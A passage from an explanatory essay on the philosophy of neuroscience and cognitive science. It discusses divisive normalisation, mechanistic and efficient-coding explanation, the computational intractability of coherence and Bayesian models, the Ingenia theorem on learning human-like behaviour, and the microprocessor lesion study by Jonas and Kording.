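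The model also implies that a pattern that excites a neuron when shown alone can suppress it when shown with another pattern. Suppose that slightly tilted stripes drive the neuron a fifth as strongly as vertical ones, and let n be 1 for simplicity. At 50 per cent contrast, the vertical stripes alone produce 50 impulses per second and the tilted stripes alone produce 10. Together they produce 60 × (50 + 10)/(10 + 50 + 50), or about 33. The tilted stripes lower the response because they add only 10 to the top of the fraction but 50 to the bottom. Researchers have recorded this effect in monkeys.

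These experiments used simple artificial patterns, but *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021) tested a version of the model on the responses of monkey neurons to natural images. The model predicted these responses better than simpler models without normalisation, but not as well as large artificial neural networks. The fitted model also suggested that, within the small region of the image that a neuron responds to, the pool gives more weight to features with a similar orientation, rather than weighting all orientations equally as textbooks describe.

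### One calculation, several causes

In fruit flies, a smell that does not excite a neuron can weaken the neuron's response to a smell that does, and the same formula fits the results. Versions of it also describe how the retina adjusts to bright and dim surroundings, how neurons in the auditory cortex respond to sounds against background noise, and how neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex respond to a reward when other rewards are available. Matteo Carandini and Heeger argued in 2012 that normalisation is a "canonical neural computation", a standard operation that the brain applies to many problems (recounted in Wajnerman Paz 2017, *Pluralistic Mechanism*).

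The biological causes appear to differ between flies and mammals. In flies, a drug that blocks the inhibitory chemical GABA greatly reduces the effect of the second smell. In the mammalian visual cortex, blocking the main fast-acting type of GABA receptor leaves the levelling-off and the effect of the horizontal stripes unchanged. Heeger's equation therefore still holds, even though the evidence contradicts the simplest reading of his suggestion about its cause. The connections between neurons may instead weaken with use, so that a connection carrying signals about both patterns passes on less about each. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (2026) cites evidence for another explanation, in which neurons excite one another in loops that amplify weak signals more than strong ones.

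The equation does not indicate that the drug will have a large effect in a fly but little effect in a monkey. A defender of the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement would conclude that the equation is a sketch of a mechanism, and that neuroscientists should fill in the circuit for each case.

### Explaining a calculation by what it is good for

Chirimuuta drew the opposite conclusion in her 2014 paper on minimal models. Filling in the details would give us one circuit for the fly and another for the monkey, but it would not explain why such different circuits perform the same calculation. She argues that they do so because the calculation codes signals efficiently.

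A neuron has a limited range of firing rates, and every impulse uses energy. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow suggested around 1960 that brains use codes that convey as much useful information as possible within such limits, partly by not duplicating information across neurons. Wajnerman Paz describes a calculation by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin that shows how the choice of code changes the number of neurons needed. Signalling which of 100 things is happening takes 100 neurons if each thing has its own neuron. If two neurons fire at a time, 15 are enough, because they form 105 different pairs. If three fire at a time, 10 are enough, because they form 120 different trios.

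If each neuron uses one unit of energy at rest and an extra A units when active, the single-neuron, pair and trio codes use 100 + A, 15 + 2A and 10 + 3A units. At a slow firing rate, where A is about 1, they use 101, 17 and 13 units, so trios use the least energy. If the neurons must fire about six times faster, so that the group can signal changes sooner, A rises to 6.4 and the totals become about 106, 28 and 29, so pairs use slightly less energy than trios.

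Normalisation can reduce redundancy between neurons and keep their responses within range. Two neurons responding to a fence in fog might have drives of 10 and 20, which rise to 40 and 80 when the fog clears and the contrast increases. Without division, both responses would quadruple, so the neurons would carry some of the same information about the fog, and both might reach their maximum response on a clear day. If σ is small enough to ignore and n is 1, dividing each drive by the sum of the two gives one third and two thirds in both conditions, so the responses depend on the fence and not on the fog.

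To give an efficient coding explanation of this sort, a researcher uses information theory, the mathematics of sending signals, to work out how a brain area could best transmit what it needs to. She then finds a calculation that would achieve this and compares it with what the neurons do. If they match, she has a reason why the neurons behave as the equation describes. Chirimuuta calls the equation used in this way an interpretative minimal model, because it leaves out the biology to describe how neurons process information.

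She defends it by the mechanists' own standard, that an explanation should let us answer questions about how things might have been different. If an animal's surroundings or task changed, the best calculation would change too. She cites 2001 work by Martin Wainwright and colleagues, in which the values in the normalisation equation shift with the statistics of what an animal has recently seen.

The explanation assumes that evolution, development or learning tends to find efficient codes. Chirimuuta accepts this but argues that the explanation does not have to describe that process. This seems reasonable when the match is close and the comparison covers several plausible alternatives. It is riskier when a researcher sees what neurons do and then looks for a problem their behaviour would solve.

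### Mechanisms that are also efficient

One of Wajnerman Paz's three replies turns Chirimuuta's argument about circuits against her own account. Neuroscientists have proposed at least six benefits of normalisation. For example, it makes photoreceptors in the retina sensitive to small changes in light, and in attention it may help the strongest signal suppress the rest. If mechanists can't explain why normalisation is so widespread because the circuits vary, Chirimuuta shouldn't be able to explain it either, since the benefits vary too. Efficiency might still explain why each individual area normalises, but a mechanistic explanation is also available for each area.

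Wajnerman Paz also argues that the equation is a very abstract description of a mechanism, not a sketch of one. A sketch has gaps because nobody knows what belongs in them, whereas modellers who use this equation may know a good deal about the circuits they leave out. They keep only what makes a difference to the effect they are explaining. Horizontal stripes would weaken the response to vertical ones whether the division came from inhibition or from tiring connections, but not if there were no division. This works well for the question about the stripes, but if a pharmacologist wants to know what a GABA blocker will do, the circuit makes a difference and the equation is incomplete.

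His remaining reply is that "how" questions must be answered before "why" questions, because nobody can explain a neuron's code by its efficiency without first establishing that the neuron uses that code. This is hard to dispute, but Chirimuuta could answer that recordings of the neuron's responses show which code it uses without revealing the circuit.

Fuentes (2023), in *Efficient Mechanisms*, tries to join the two kinds of explanation by making efficiency part of what a mechanism is for. On his definition, a mechanism has an efficient function if it regularly performs its task for the larger system, using a strategy that makes the best trade-off between resources, such as energy, and performance, such as speed. A description of the parts explains how the task gets done, and the trade-off explains why it gets done that way. Fuentes adds that not everything that computes is efficient in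 this sense. For example, logic gates made from vacuum tubes use more energy and take longer than gates made from transistors.

"Best" is hard to define. Fuentes admits that researchers often don't know whether a strategy is the best possible or only the best available. In some cases there is a mathematical standard, such as Claude Shannon's limit on how much error-free information a noisy channel can carry. In others, researchers who compare the strategy with different alternatives could reach different conclusions about the same neurons.

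Some models already do both jobs. *Normative and mechanistic model of an adaptive circuit for efficient encoding* (2023) describes a circuit in the fly's olfactory system. The circuit makes the responses of the smell receptors less alike, as they should be under efficient coding theory, and produces something close to Heeger's division. It removes only part of the similarity, and there is a theoretical reason for that too, since removing all of it could amplify random noise. A modeller can use the same equations to study what the circuit is good for and what would happen if one of its connections were cut.

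### A function that mathematicians already understand

In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan defends a different way of explaining without the full mechanism. Her main example is how people keep their eyes still. People can hold their gaze for twenty seconds or more after a quick eye movement, even in complete darkness, so the brain must store the eyes' position. Brief pulses that specify velocity move the eyes. A network in the brainstem adds up these pulses, counting movements to the right as positive and to the left as negative, and a second network uses the total to set the tension of the eye muscles.

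Adding up velocities over time to get a position is integration, one of the basic operations of calculus. If the eyes start straight ahead and move right at 200 degrees per second for 0.05 seconds, they end up 10 degrees to the right. If they then move left at 100 degrees per second for 0.04 seconds, they end up 6 degrees to the right.

Egan argues that this explains something before anyone describes the neurons. Mathematicians understood integration long before anyone applied it to the brain, and once we recognise the network as an integrator, we can predict its output for untested sequences of movements. We also need to know why the calculation helps the person in their surroundings. Another of her examples is Shimon Ullman's proposal that people see the shape of a moving object by calculating the one rigid shape that fits three views of four points on it. This works because most objects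 are rigid, so we can expect errors when an object bends.

In the integrator model that H. Sebastian Seung developed in the 1990s, every unit connects to every other, and only the state of the whole network represents the eyes' position. Egan points out that a whole is not one of its own components, so the most important variable has no component to correspond to. The model therefore fails the mapping requirement. This failure is unusual because it does not come from a lack of neural detail.

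Egan has found a real problem with the wording of the requirement. It is less clear that she has found an explanation without a mechanism, since Seung's model shows how interacting units hold the total steady, and she allows that such an account would be mechanistic in an intuitive sense. The mathematical function and the network are also useful for different questions. If an integrator lost a tenth of its total every second, eyes aimed 10 degrees to the right would drift back to about 3.5 degrees after ten seconds. We can work that out from the function without knowing anything about neurons, but we need the network to find out which injury would cause such a leak.

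Egan's account also bears on whether a calculation found in very different systems deserves its own name. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro has argued that if two systems really do the same job in different ways, the only things true of both will be "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps catch mice. Egan replies that brains and pocket calculators both add, almost certainly by different methods, and that knowing they add lets us predict their answers for an enormous range of numbers. The same reply works for normalisation, because someone who has studied only responses to stripes can use the equation to predict that a second smell will weaken a fly's response to the first.

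### Boxes without a place in the brain

Psychologists often explain behaviour with diagrams of boxes and arrows, which are usually far less precise than Heeger's equation. In 2011, Piccinini and Craver argued that such models are sketches of mechanisms, which neuroscientists will complete. Weiskopf disagrees in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*. He argues that a box stands for something that does a certain job, and that the model does not necessarily imply that the job happens in one place. He compares this with how economists can explain a central bank's role in an economy without asking where the markets are.

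Weiskopf argues that we can know the boxes are more than an arbitrary way of dividing up the mind because psychologists can manipulate what is in them. His example is Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, the system that holds a few items in mind for a short time. One of its boxes is the "phonological loop", which stores words by their sound and refreshes them by silent speech. If this is right, lists of words that sound alike should be harder to remember, and people do remember "man, cat, map, cab, can" less well than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen". Similarity in meaning does not have this effect.

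The model makes a subtler prediction about written words, which can enter the sound store only through silent speech. Someone who has to keep repeating an irrelevant word aloud should therefore be unable to store them by sound, so similar-sounding words should be no harder to remember than others. Experiments confirmed this too.

Weiskopf distinguishes two ways to improve such a model. A psychologist can describe the loop more precisely, for example by specifying how it codes sounds, or a neuroscientist can explain how neurons implement it. He regards the neuroscientist's account as explaining something new, and the psychologist's explanation does not require it. Similarly, we can explain a broken window by the stone that hit it without tracing the stone's history back to the Big Bang.

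He also argues that a simplification can explain better than a detailed description. Engineers treat water as a continuous substance, although it consists of molecules. Under the right conditions, a huge number of molecules behaves just as a continuous substance would, so the simpler description captures the causes at work more efficiently. A list of every molecule's position would make the pattern hard to see.

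Baddeley's model passes the test of intervention for changes to the words and the task, the changes psychologists usually make. But relying on behaviour alone is risky. In research on memory search, the same response times fitted both serial and parallel models for years. Weiskopf can accept evidence from brain recordings in such a case, because he claims only that the model it supports may still be a psychological one.

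### When the missing detail matters

In 2014 Chirimuuta argued that leaving out biology could be a strength. Ten years later, in her book *The Brain Abstracted*, she stressed the risks. She still thinks neuroscientists have to simplify, because the brain is too complicated to understand otherwise, but she argues that they then forget what they left out. In *The Details Might Just Matter*, she borrows the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's name for this mistake, the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", or treating an abstraction as if it were the thing itself.

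The literal interpretation, as Chirimuuta calls it, is that a computational model describes computations that really take place in the brain, and that the rest of the biology only supports them. She prefers to treat the model as an analogy between brains and computers, useful only where the two are alike. Engineers deliberately separate a computer's program from its hardware, so programmers can ignore the chips. Nobody designed the brain that way, and Chirimuuta cites research suggesting that brain tissue doesn't divide cleanly into parts that do the thinking and parts that keep it alive. She suspects that consciousness, in particular, may depend on living cells.

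In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Figdor objects that leaving things out does not make a description badly wrong. A tourist map omits most of a city but shows correctly how the landmarks are arranged. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations leave out much about neurons but still capture something real about the nerve impulse. Figdor accepts that current models of the brain are deficient, but sees no argument that better ones could never include whatever matters. She wants Chirimuuta to say which omitted features matter, and why.

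In her reply to Figdor, Chirimuuta ties explanation to understanding. She thinks people cannot make sense of relationships among more than about ten quantities at once, while the brain's activity during a task probably involves more. Scientists can therefore have many partial explanations, but no single theory that captures everything relevant. She adds that the units in artificial neural networks lack the shape and chemistry that affect how real neurons work. Figdor was not persuaded that what counts as an explanation should depend on what people can grasp.

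Chirimuuta and Figdor disagree less than Figdor's title implies, because Chirimuuta accepts that simplified models explain some things. She also makes the much stronger claim that no digital computer could reproduce an animal's general intelligence and sentience, and Figdor is right that the brain's complexity does not prove it. The advice not to read models literally is sound even if that claim is false. The tourist map can be trusted because someone has checked it against the streets, and modellers have to make the same check for each feature they leave out.

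That comparison has already revealed an important omission in models of normalisation. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* (2020) found that, in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, suppression from surrounding patterns differed between layers in how far it reached, which patterns caused it and how soon it began. Modellers often leave out these differences by assuming that all the neurons in one area share a single normalisation process. One such process may be enough to describe the area's average response, but predicting when the neurons in a particular layer will fire more slowly requires several.

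## Exact inference: computable in principle, too slow in practice

Heeger's equation leaves out much of the biology, but computing it takes only a few multiplications and a division, which neurons could plausibly do in a fraction of a second. Other models in cognitive science require more calculation than any brain or computer could finish.

Suppose someone comes home to find the kitchen window broken and the television gone. A burglar would explain both, while a stray football would explain only the window. Most people would suspect a burglar within seconds. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) propose that people reach such conclusions by accepting the most coherent set of beliefs.

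In their model, a person accepts or rejects each possible belief. A positive constraint links two beliefs that fit together, such as a hypothesis and something it explains, and the person satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative constraint links two beliefs that conflict, and the person satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the coherence of a set of choices is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies.

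Suppose the conflict between the burglar and the football has a weight of 2, and each of the three explanatory links has a weight of 1. If the person accepts the burglar, the broken window and the missing television but rejects the football, she breaks only the link between the football and the window, so she scores 4. She would also score 4 if she reversed all four choices, which would mean denying that the window was broken. In Chapter 6 of their modelling textbook, Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) point out that on this version of the model, people could reverse everything they believe, and decide that the Moon is made of cheese, without any loss of coherence. Thagard and Verbeurgt address this by giving observations some weight of their own. If each accepted observation adds 1, the burglar interpretation scores 6 and no other combination scores more than 5.

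### Checking every combination

The obvious way to find the best set of beliefs is to score every combination. A Turing machine would eventually finish doing this, so the best set is computable, but each added belief doubles the number of combinations. Four beliefs have 16 combinations. Fifty have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which would take some 36,000 years to check at one per millisecond. A hundred have about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and Thagard and Verbeurgt estimate that each of us has thousands or millions of beliefs.

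The same difficulty arises in Bayesian inference, which many psychologists use to model perception, learning and reasoning. It calculates the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence, starting from the probability before that evidence, called the prior. Suppose that each day there is a 1 per cent chance of a burglar and, independently, a 4 per cent chance of a stray football. Either would certainly break the window, and nothing else would. The chance of a burglar alone is 0.0096, of a football alone 0.0396, and of both 0.0004. These add up to 0.0496, and the cases with a burglar account for 0.01 of that, so a broken window raises the probability of a burglar from 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. If burglars always take the television, and it otherwise goes missing one day in a thousand, then finding it gone too raises the probability to 99.6 per cent.

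Two possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in four ways. Fifty can combine in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ ways, and the obvious method of exact inference adds up the probabilities of all of them.

### Why a better method is unlikely

A method may be slow only because nobody has thought hard enough about the problem. For example, sorting fifty numbered cards by trying every possible order could mean checking about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, but anyone can sort them by hand in a few minutes.

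A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that stays realistic as the problem grows. Computer scientists usually take this to mean that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, n. For fifty beliefs, a method that takes n³ steps needs 125,000 steps, or about two minutes at one per millisecond. Doubling the number of beliefs multiplies n³ by eight but squares the number of combinations, 2ⁿ.

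There is strong evidence that finding the most coherent beliefs is not tractable. The evidence concerns a large class of problems called NP. Many puzzles in this class have solutions that are easy to check but apparently hard to find, such as fitting hundreds of exams into a timetable without clashes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also provide a fast method for every problem in NP.

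Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that their problem is NP-hard by showing that it includes MAX CUT, another NP-hard problem. MAX CUT is like the problem of a host who wants to divide guests between two rooms so as to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. If each guest is a belief and each quarrel is a negative constraint, the most coherent choice of which beliefs to accept and which to reject gives the best division of the guests. A fast method for finding the most coherent set of beliefs would therefore solve the host's problem, and through it the timetable and everything else in NP. No one has found such a method in decades of searching, and most computer scientists believe that none can exist, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard too, according to *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*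 (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014).

In *The Unexplained Intellect*, Mole argues that these limits would apply to the brain even if it did not work like a Turing machine. Mole gives the example of printing every way to colour a grid of twenty by twenty squares in black and white. No machine of any kind could finish, because there are 2⁴⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of nanoseconds since the universe began. More generally, Mole argues that a task that takes a Turing machine exponential time would also take nearly any other physical system exponential time. Unlike the Church–Turing thesis, this claim is about speed and depends on the laws of physics. Quantum computers may be exceptions, but Mole thinks that organisms are too warm and too large to exploit the same effects. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues add that reports of soap bubbles and folding proteins solving NP-hard problems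 quickly have not held up.

### The tractable cognition thesis

In 2008 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij defended the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that a theory of what the mind computes must describe something people could compute with realistic amounts of time and memory. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* traces the idea to her and Marcello Frixione. The thesis applies to Marr's first question, what a system computes, so it can count against a theory before anyone has proposed a procedure. It can also count against a theory that fits every experiment so far, since experiments usually involve small problems.

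Researchers disagree about how to define "realistic". Van Rooij's dissertation, *Tractable cognition*, considers two versions of the thesis. The stricter version allows only problems solvable in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input size. The more permissive version, fixed-parameter tractability, allows the number of steps to grow very rapidly with one feature of the problem, as long as that feature stays small in ordinary life.

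Suppose that ten of a person's fifty beliefs are hypotheses, the other forty are observations, and no two observations are directly linked. Once she has decided which hypotheses to accept, she can decide about each observation separately by comparing the weights for and against it. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to choose among the hypotheses, and each leaves forty simple decisions. That makes 40,960 steps, or about 41 seconds at one per millisecond, instead of 36,000 years. Doubling the observations to eighty would only double the time, but doubling the hypotheses to twenty would increase it to more than eleven hours.

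Psychologists can test whether people find the most coherent beliefs by a method like this. If so, people should cope well with a lot of evidence but badly with many hypotheses at once. The opposite pattern would be evidence against the theory, even if the theory correctly predicted what people concluded about the burglar.

In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues applied this approach to a theory of analogy in which people match the objects and relations in one situation to those in another. The theory's calculations are intractable in general but tractable when the analogy involves few objects. The student thesis *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* derives the prediction that people should find small analogies quickly and do worse as the number of objects grows. This is a weak test on its own, because almost any theory predicts that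 people do worse when they have more to keep in mind. A stronger test would also increase some other feature that, according to the theory, should not impair performance.

The evidence so far is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews studies of how people categorise objects, understand sentences and reason about one another. In several cases the strict version of the thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version succeeds. But in one case of social reasoning, the problems people find difficult are not the ones hardest to compute.

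### Behaving as if one had calculated

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, prominent advocates of Bayesian models of reasoning, accept that the exact calculations are often intractable but deny that this undermines the models. Aerodynamics helps explain the shape of a bird's wing even though birds don't know aerodynamics. Similarly, they argue, a Bayesian model can explain why people reason as they do even if people only behave as if they had done the calculations.

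Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues consider several things this might mean. If people arrive at the right answers unconsciously, or by spreading activity through a network of neurons, they are still using a method, and NP-hardness rules out any method that is fast and correct for every input. The answers also could not all have evolved in advance, as the shape of the wing did. A wing solves one recurring problem, whereas people form beliefs about situations that no ancestor ever met, and storing an answer for each would require a lookup table too large for any brain.

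### Whether approximation helps

The more common reply is that people find good answers instead of the best ones. Thagard and Verbeurgt's results seem encouraging here. They describe an algorithm whose expected score is guaranteed to be at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. They also use neural networks in which each unit stands for a belief, excites the units for beliefs that fit with it and inhibits the units for beliefs that conflict with it. These networks have no such guarantee, but one program of this type has handled more than a dozen scientific and legal disputes, some with over 150 propositions, and always settled within 200 rounds of updating. In the cases Thagard and Verbeurgt compared, the networks gave the same answers as the guaranteed algorithm except when there were ties.

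However, a nearly maximal score doesn't guarantee nearly the right beliefs. Suppose that fifty beliefs support one another through links with a total weight of 99, and one of them is an observation that adds 1 to the score if accepted. Accepting all fifty beliefs gives the maximum score of 100, while rejecting them all gives 99. A person who rejected them all would therefore reach 99 per cent of the maximum while being wrong about every belief. Blokpoel and van Rooij note that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee to get all but a fixed number of the beliefs right.

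Approximation also changes the theory. Van Rooij and Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, criticise Thagard and Verbeurgt's account for conceptual confusions. The 2014 paper explains the problem with heuristics, which are shortcuts without a guarantee. If a shortcut sometimes gives a different answer from the exact calculation, the two make different predictions about people, and at most one can be right in those cases. A researcher who believes people use the shortcut should therefore adopt its output as the theory of what they compute.

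One of Thagard and Verbeurgt's methods illustrates the difference. A person using it considers beliefs one at a time and accepts each one if that would add more to the score than rejecting it. If she considers the window, the football and the burglar in that order, she accepts the first two and rejects the burglar, because the conflict with the football outweighs the link to the window. If she considers the burglar before the football, she accepts the burglar. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that people may sometimes reason in this limited way. An experimenter could test this by presenting the same facts in different orders to different people, since the order would make no difference if people always maximised coherence.

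Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the probabilities in Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general. This is because one can encode a logic puzzle as a network of probabilities in which one probability is close to 1 if the puzzle has a solution and 0 if it has none. Even a rough estimate of that probability would show whether the puzzle has a solution. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued that approximation therefore does not make intractable Bayesian models tractable. According to the 2014 paper, it is also NP-hard to find the most probable explanation of some evidence, one that is nearly as probable, or even one with a probability above zero.

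### Easy cases, samples and limited resources

These results all concern methods that must work for every possible input. Defenders of Bayesian models can reply that everyday problems are easier than the worst cases. For example, exact inference is fast when each event has only one direct cause, because an algorithm can then compute the probabilities one link at a time.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues accept this reply and build on it. Birds can fly in ordinary weather but not in every storm, and people may likewise reason well only within a normal range of situations. A Bayesian theory restricted to that range could be both rational and tractable. But its defenders need to specify what makes ordinary situations easy and check that people's surroundings have that feature, rather than just assert that typical cases are easy.

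Another proposal is that people imagine a few possibilities instead of calculating probabilities. Suppose an exact calculation would give the burglar a 70 per cent chance. If scenarios come to mind in proportion to their probability, someone who imagines one scenario and acts on it will be right 58 per cent of the time. Going with the majority of three imagined scenarios raises this to 61 per cent, and someone who did the whole calculation would be right only 70 per cent of the time. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that, because thinking takes time, a few such samples are often the best choice. Sampling, unlike exact calculation, also predicts that people's answers to the same question will vary.

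The difficulty is coming up with scenarios that fit the evidence. The simplest method is to imagine scenarios at random, in proportion to how common they are, and discard those that don't fit. If the evidence consists of thirty independent details, each with an even chance of being true, only about one scenario in a billion will fit. Finding one would take about twelve days at one scenario per millisecond. There are much better sampling methods, but Dagum and Luby's result implies that none is fast and accurate in every case. Sampling is a promising account of some kinds of reasoning, especially when it predicts the errors people make, but it doesn't make inference tractable in general.

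Researchers using resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have done much to develop, look for the procedure that would give the best results for someone with limited time and memory, rather than for the best answer itself. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argue that this does not remove the problem, because evolution would have had to find the best procedure, and that search may also be intractable.

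A resource-rational theorist can answer that evolution and learning only had to find a good procedure. That is much more plausible, but it weakens the explanation because many procedures could be good. Researchers can no longer infer which one people use by working out which is optimal. They would need evidence from errors, delays and the order in which people consider things.

### Whether Bayesian models can fit anything

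Other critics make the opposite complaint, that these models explain too much. In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that many Bayesian models explain behaviour by its rationality alone, with little attention to psychological mechanisms or to measurements of people's surroundings. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that modellers can choose the priors, the possible hypotheses and the person's goals so freely that they can make almost any behaviour look rational after the fact.

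In the broken-window example, the model starts with a 1 per cent prior for a burglar and gives a 20 per cent probability of one when only the window is broken. If people in an experiment said 80 per cent, the modeller could reproduce their answer by raising the prior to about 14 per cent and explaining that people worry about burglars. The model would then fit the data without having predicted them.

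Advocates replied that Bayesian inference is a framework for building theories, so nobody should expect a single experiment to refute it. Each model makes definite predictions once the modeller has fixed its assumptions. The advocates also denied assuming that people are always optimal.

This answer is reasonable when researchers fix the assumptions independently. In 2006 Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to estimate totals from partial information, such as how long a man of a given age would live or how much money a film would eventually make. They took most of the priors from real statistics instead of adjusting them to fit the answers, and people's typical predictions were close to the Bayesian ones in most cases. In 2008 Michael Mozer and colleagues showed that the same group results could arise if each person remembered only two examples. The original model's good fit to the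 group therefore did not establish that any individual had carried out the calculation.

Requiring models to be tractable also helps by limiting modellers' freedom. Even a modeller who can choose any prior and any set of hypotheses may be unable to find a version that both fits the data and could run in a realistic time. This requirement does not single out one theory, though, because many different calculations are fast enough to meet it.

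### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply complexity theory to the task of building models of the mind. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to use machine learning to produce a program that behaves like a human from examples of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. They assume that the examples contain no errors, that she can use any present or future learning method, and that a suitable program exists.

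The standard of success is low. If a situation allows 100 possible behaviours and people might show any of 5 of them, a random guess is human-like 5 per cent of the time. The program only has to beat chance by a margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than one over a fixed power of their size. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. The authors call her task AI-by-Learning, and their Ingenia Theorem states that it is intractable.

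The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of ones and zeros, each with a label of 1 or 0, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program below a certain size gets every label right, or no program below that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method:

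1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and let her method learn from a set of samples.
2. Test the resulting program on new samples.
3. Repeat this enough times to rule out bad luck, and keep the best program.

If the best program clearly beats random guessing, the labels must follow a perfect rule; otherwise, they almost certainly don't follow one. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which would contradict Hirahara's result.

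Van Rooij and her co-authors argue that AI systems built in the next few decades can only be "decoys", which look human in casual tests but go wrong in a vast number of situations. They think it would be a mistake to treat these systems as models of the mind. They also reject what they call makeism, the view that people can build cognition and that building it would be enough to explain it. They still think computation is valuable for stating theories precisely and for working out what could and could not be true.

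In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof addresses a different problem from the one described. The problem is described as learning from examples of human behaviour, but the proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one designed to be unlearnable, such as a cryptographic code. The theorem therefore establishes that no fast method can learn from every such source, but not that human behaviour is a source that no fast method can learn from.

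Guerzhoy points out that the same argument would rule out any program learning to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, although programs learned to do so years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a certain level. Images are highly structured, and a learning method can succeed if its built-in tendencies, known as inductive biases, suit that structure. Human behaviour is structured too. For example, chess players mostly make legal moves.

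The authors present their result as a lower limit on the real difficulty, because Dr Ingenia has perfect data and only has to meet a low standard. Guerzhoy replies that they may also have made her task harder by requiring her method to work for every source. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. It may not be enough to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that nobody could work out from examples, because people can do very little of this in their heads, and learning might be much easier if the data included their written working. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human-like behaviour is intractable.

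His objection seems right. It leaves the theorem intact but blocks the inference from it to predictions about real AI systems. Those predictions have also fared badly. By late 2026 the best AI systems often matched or surpassed skilled people at programming and mathematics. That progress is evidence against using the theorem to forecast what engineers can achieve with the data people actually produce, though it cannot refute the theorem itself, which covers all possible sources of data and situations of unlimited size. Language models also predict the next word of human writing far more often than chance, and the formal definition of success requires only a modest advantage over chance.

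The warning about decoys should be considered separately from the theorem, because very capable programs may, like Block's Martians, be poor models of people. Someone who wants to know why people misjudge probabilities or struggle with long analogies will learn little from a program that does neither. The case against makeism doesn't depend on the theorem either, since even if Dr Ingenia's program succeeded, it might be only weakly equivalent to a person.

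## Simulating the whole system: a microprocessor and animal brains

Researchers can copy a system part by part and let its behaviour follow from how the parts interact, instead of training a program to imitate that behaviour. Enthusiasts have copied a computer chip this way, and neuroscientists are trying to do the same with the nervous systems of worms, flies and rodents.

The chip is the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. The enthusiasts dissolved its casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. They then wrote a program that calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire from moment to moment. The program is accurate enough to run the original games.

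Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used this simulation to test the popular belief that neuroscientists mainly lack data. They had all the data they could want about the chip and already knew how it worked, so they could check the conclusions that standard methods of brain research would produce. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as an animal's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation ran about a thousand times too slowly for anyone to play the games, so the chip only had to start them up.

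### Donkey Kong transistors

Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by finding out what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture:

| Effect of the fault | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

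(These published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

A researcher who knew nothing about processors might claim to have discovered "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this sort of finding grossly misleading, because transistors do small, general jobs such as helping to add binary digits. Suppose Donkey Kong has to add 8 and 8 as it starts up (1000 + 1000 = 10000 in binary), while the other games only add numbers such as 5 and 2 (101 + 010 = 111). A fault in the circuit that carries a 1 from the fourth column to the fifth would stop only Donkey Kong, even though the circuit is not specific to that game.

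We can use the lesion results to answer some questions about interventions, such as which of the three games will fail if a particular transistor sticks. But we can't use them to predict whether a fourth game will fail, because that depends on which calculations that game does.

Researchers also plot how a neuron's firing rate varies with a stimulus, in a graph called a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. None of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arises because both the chip's activity and the picture change between stages of the game.

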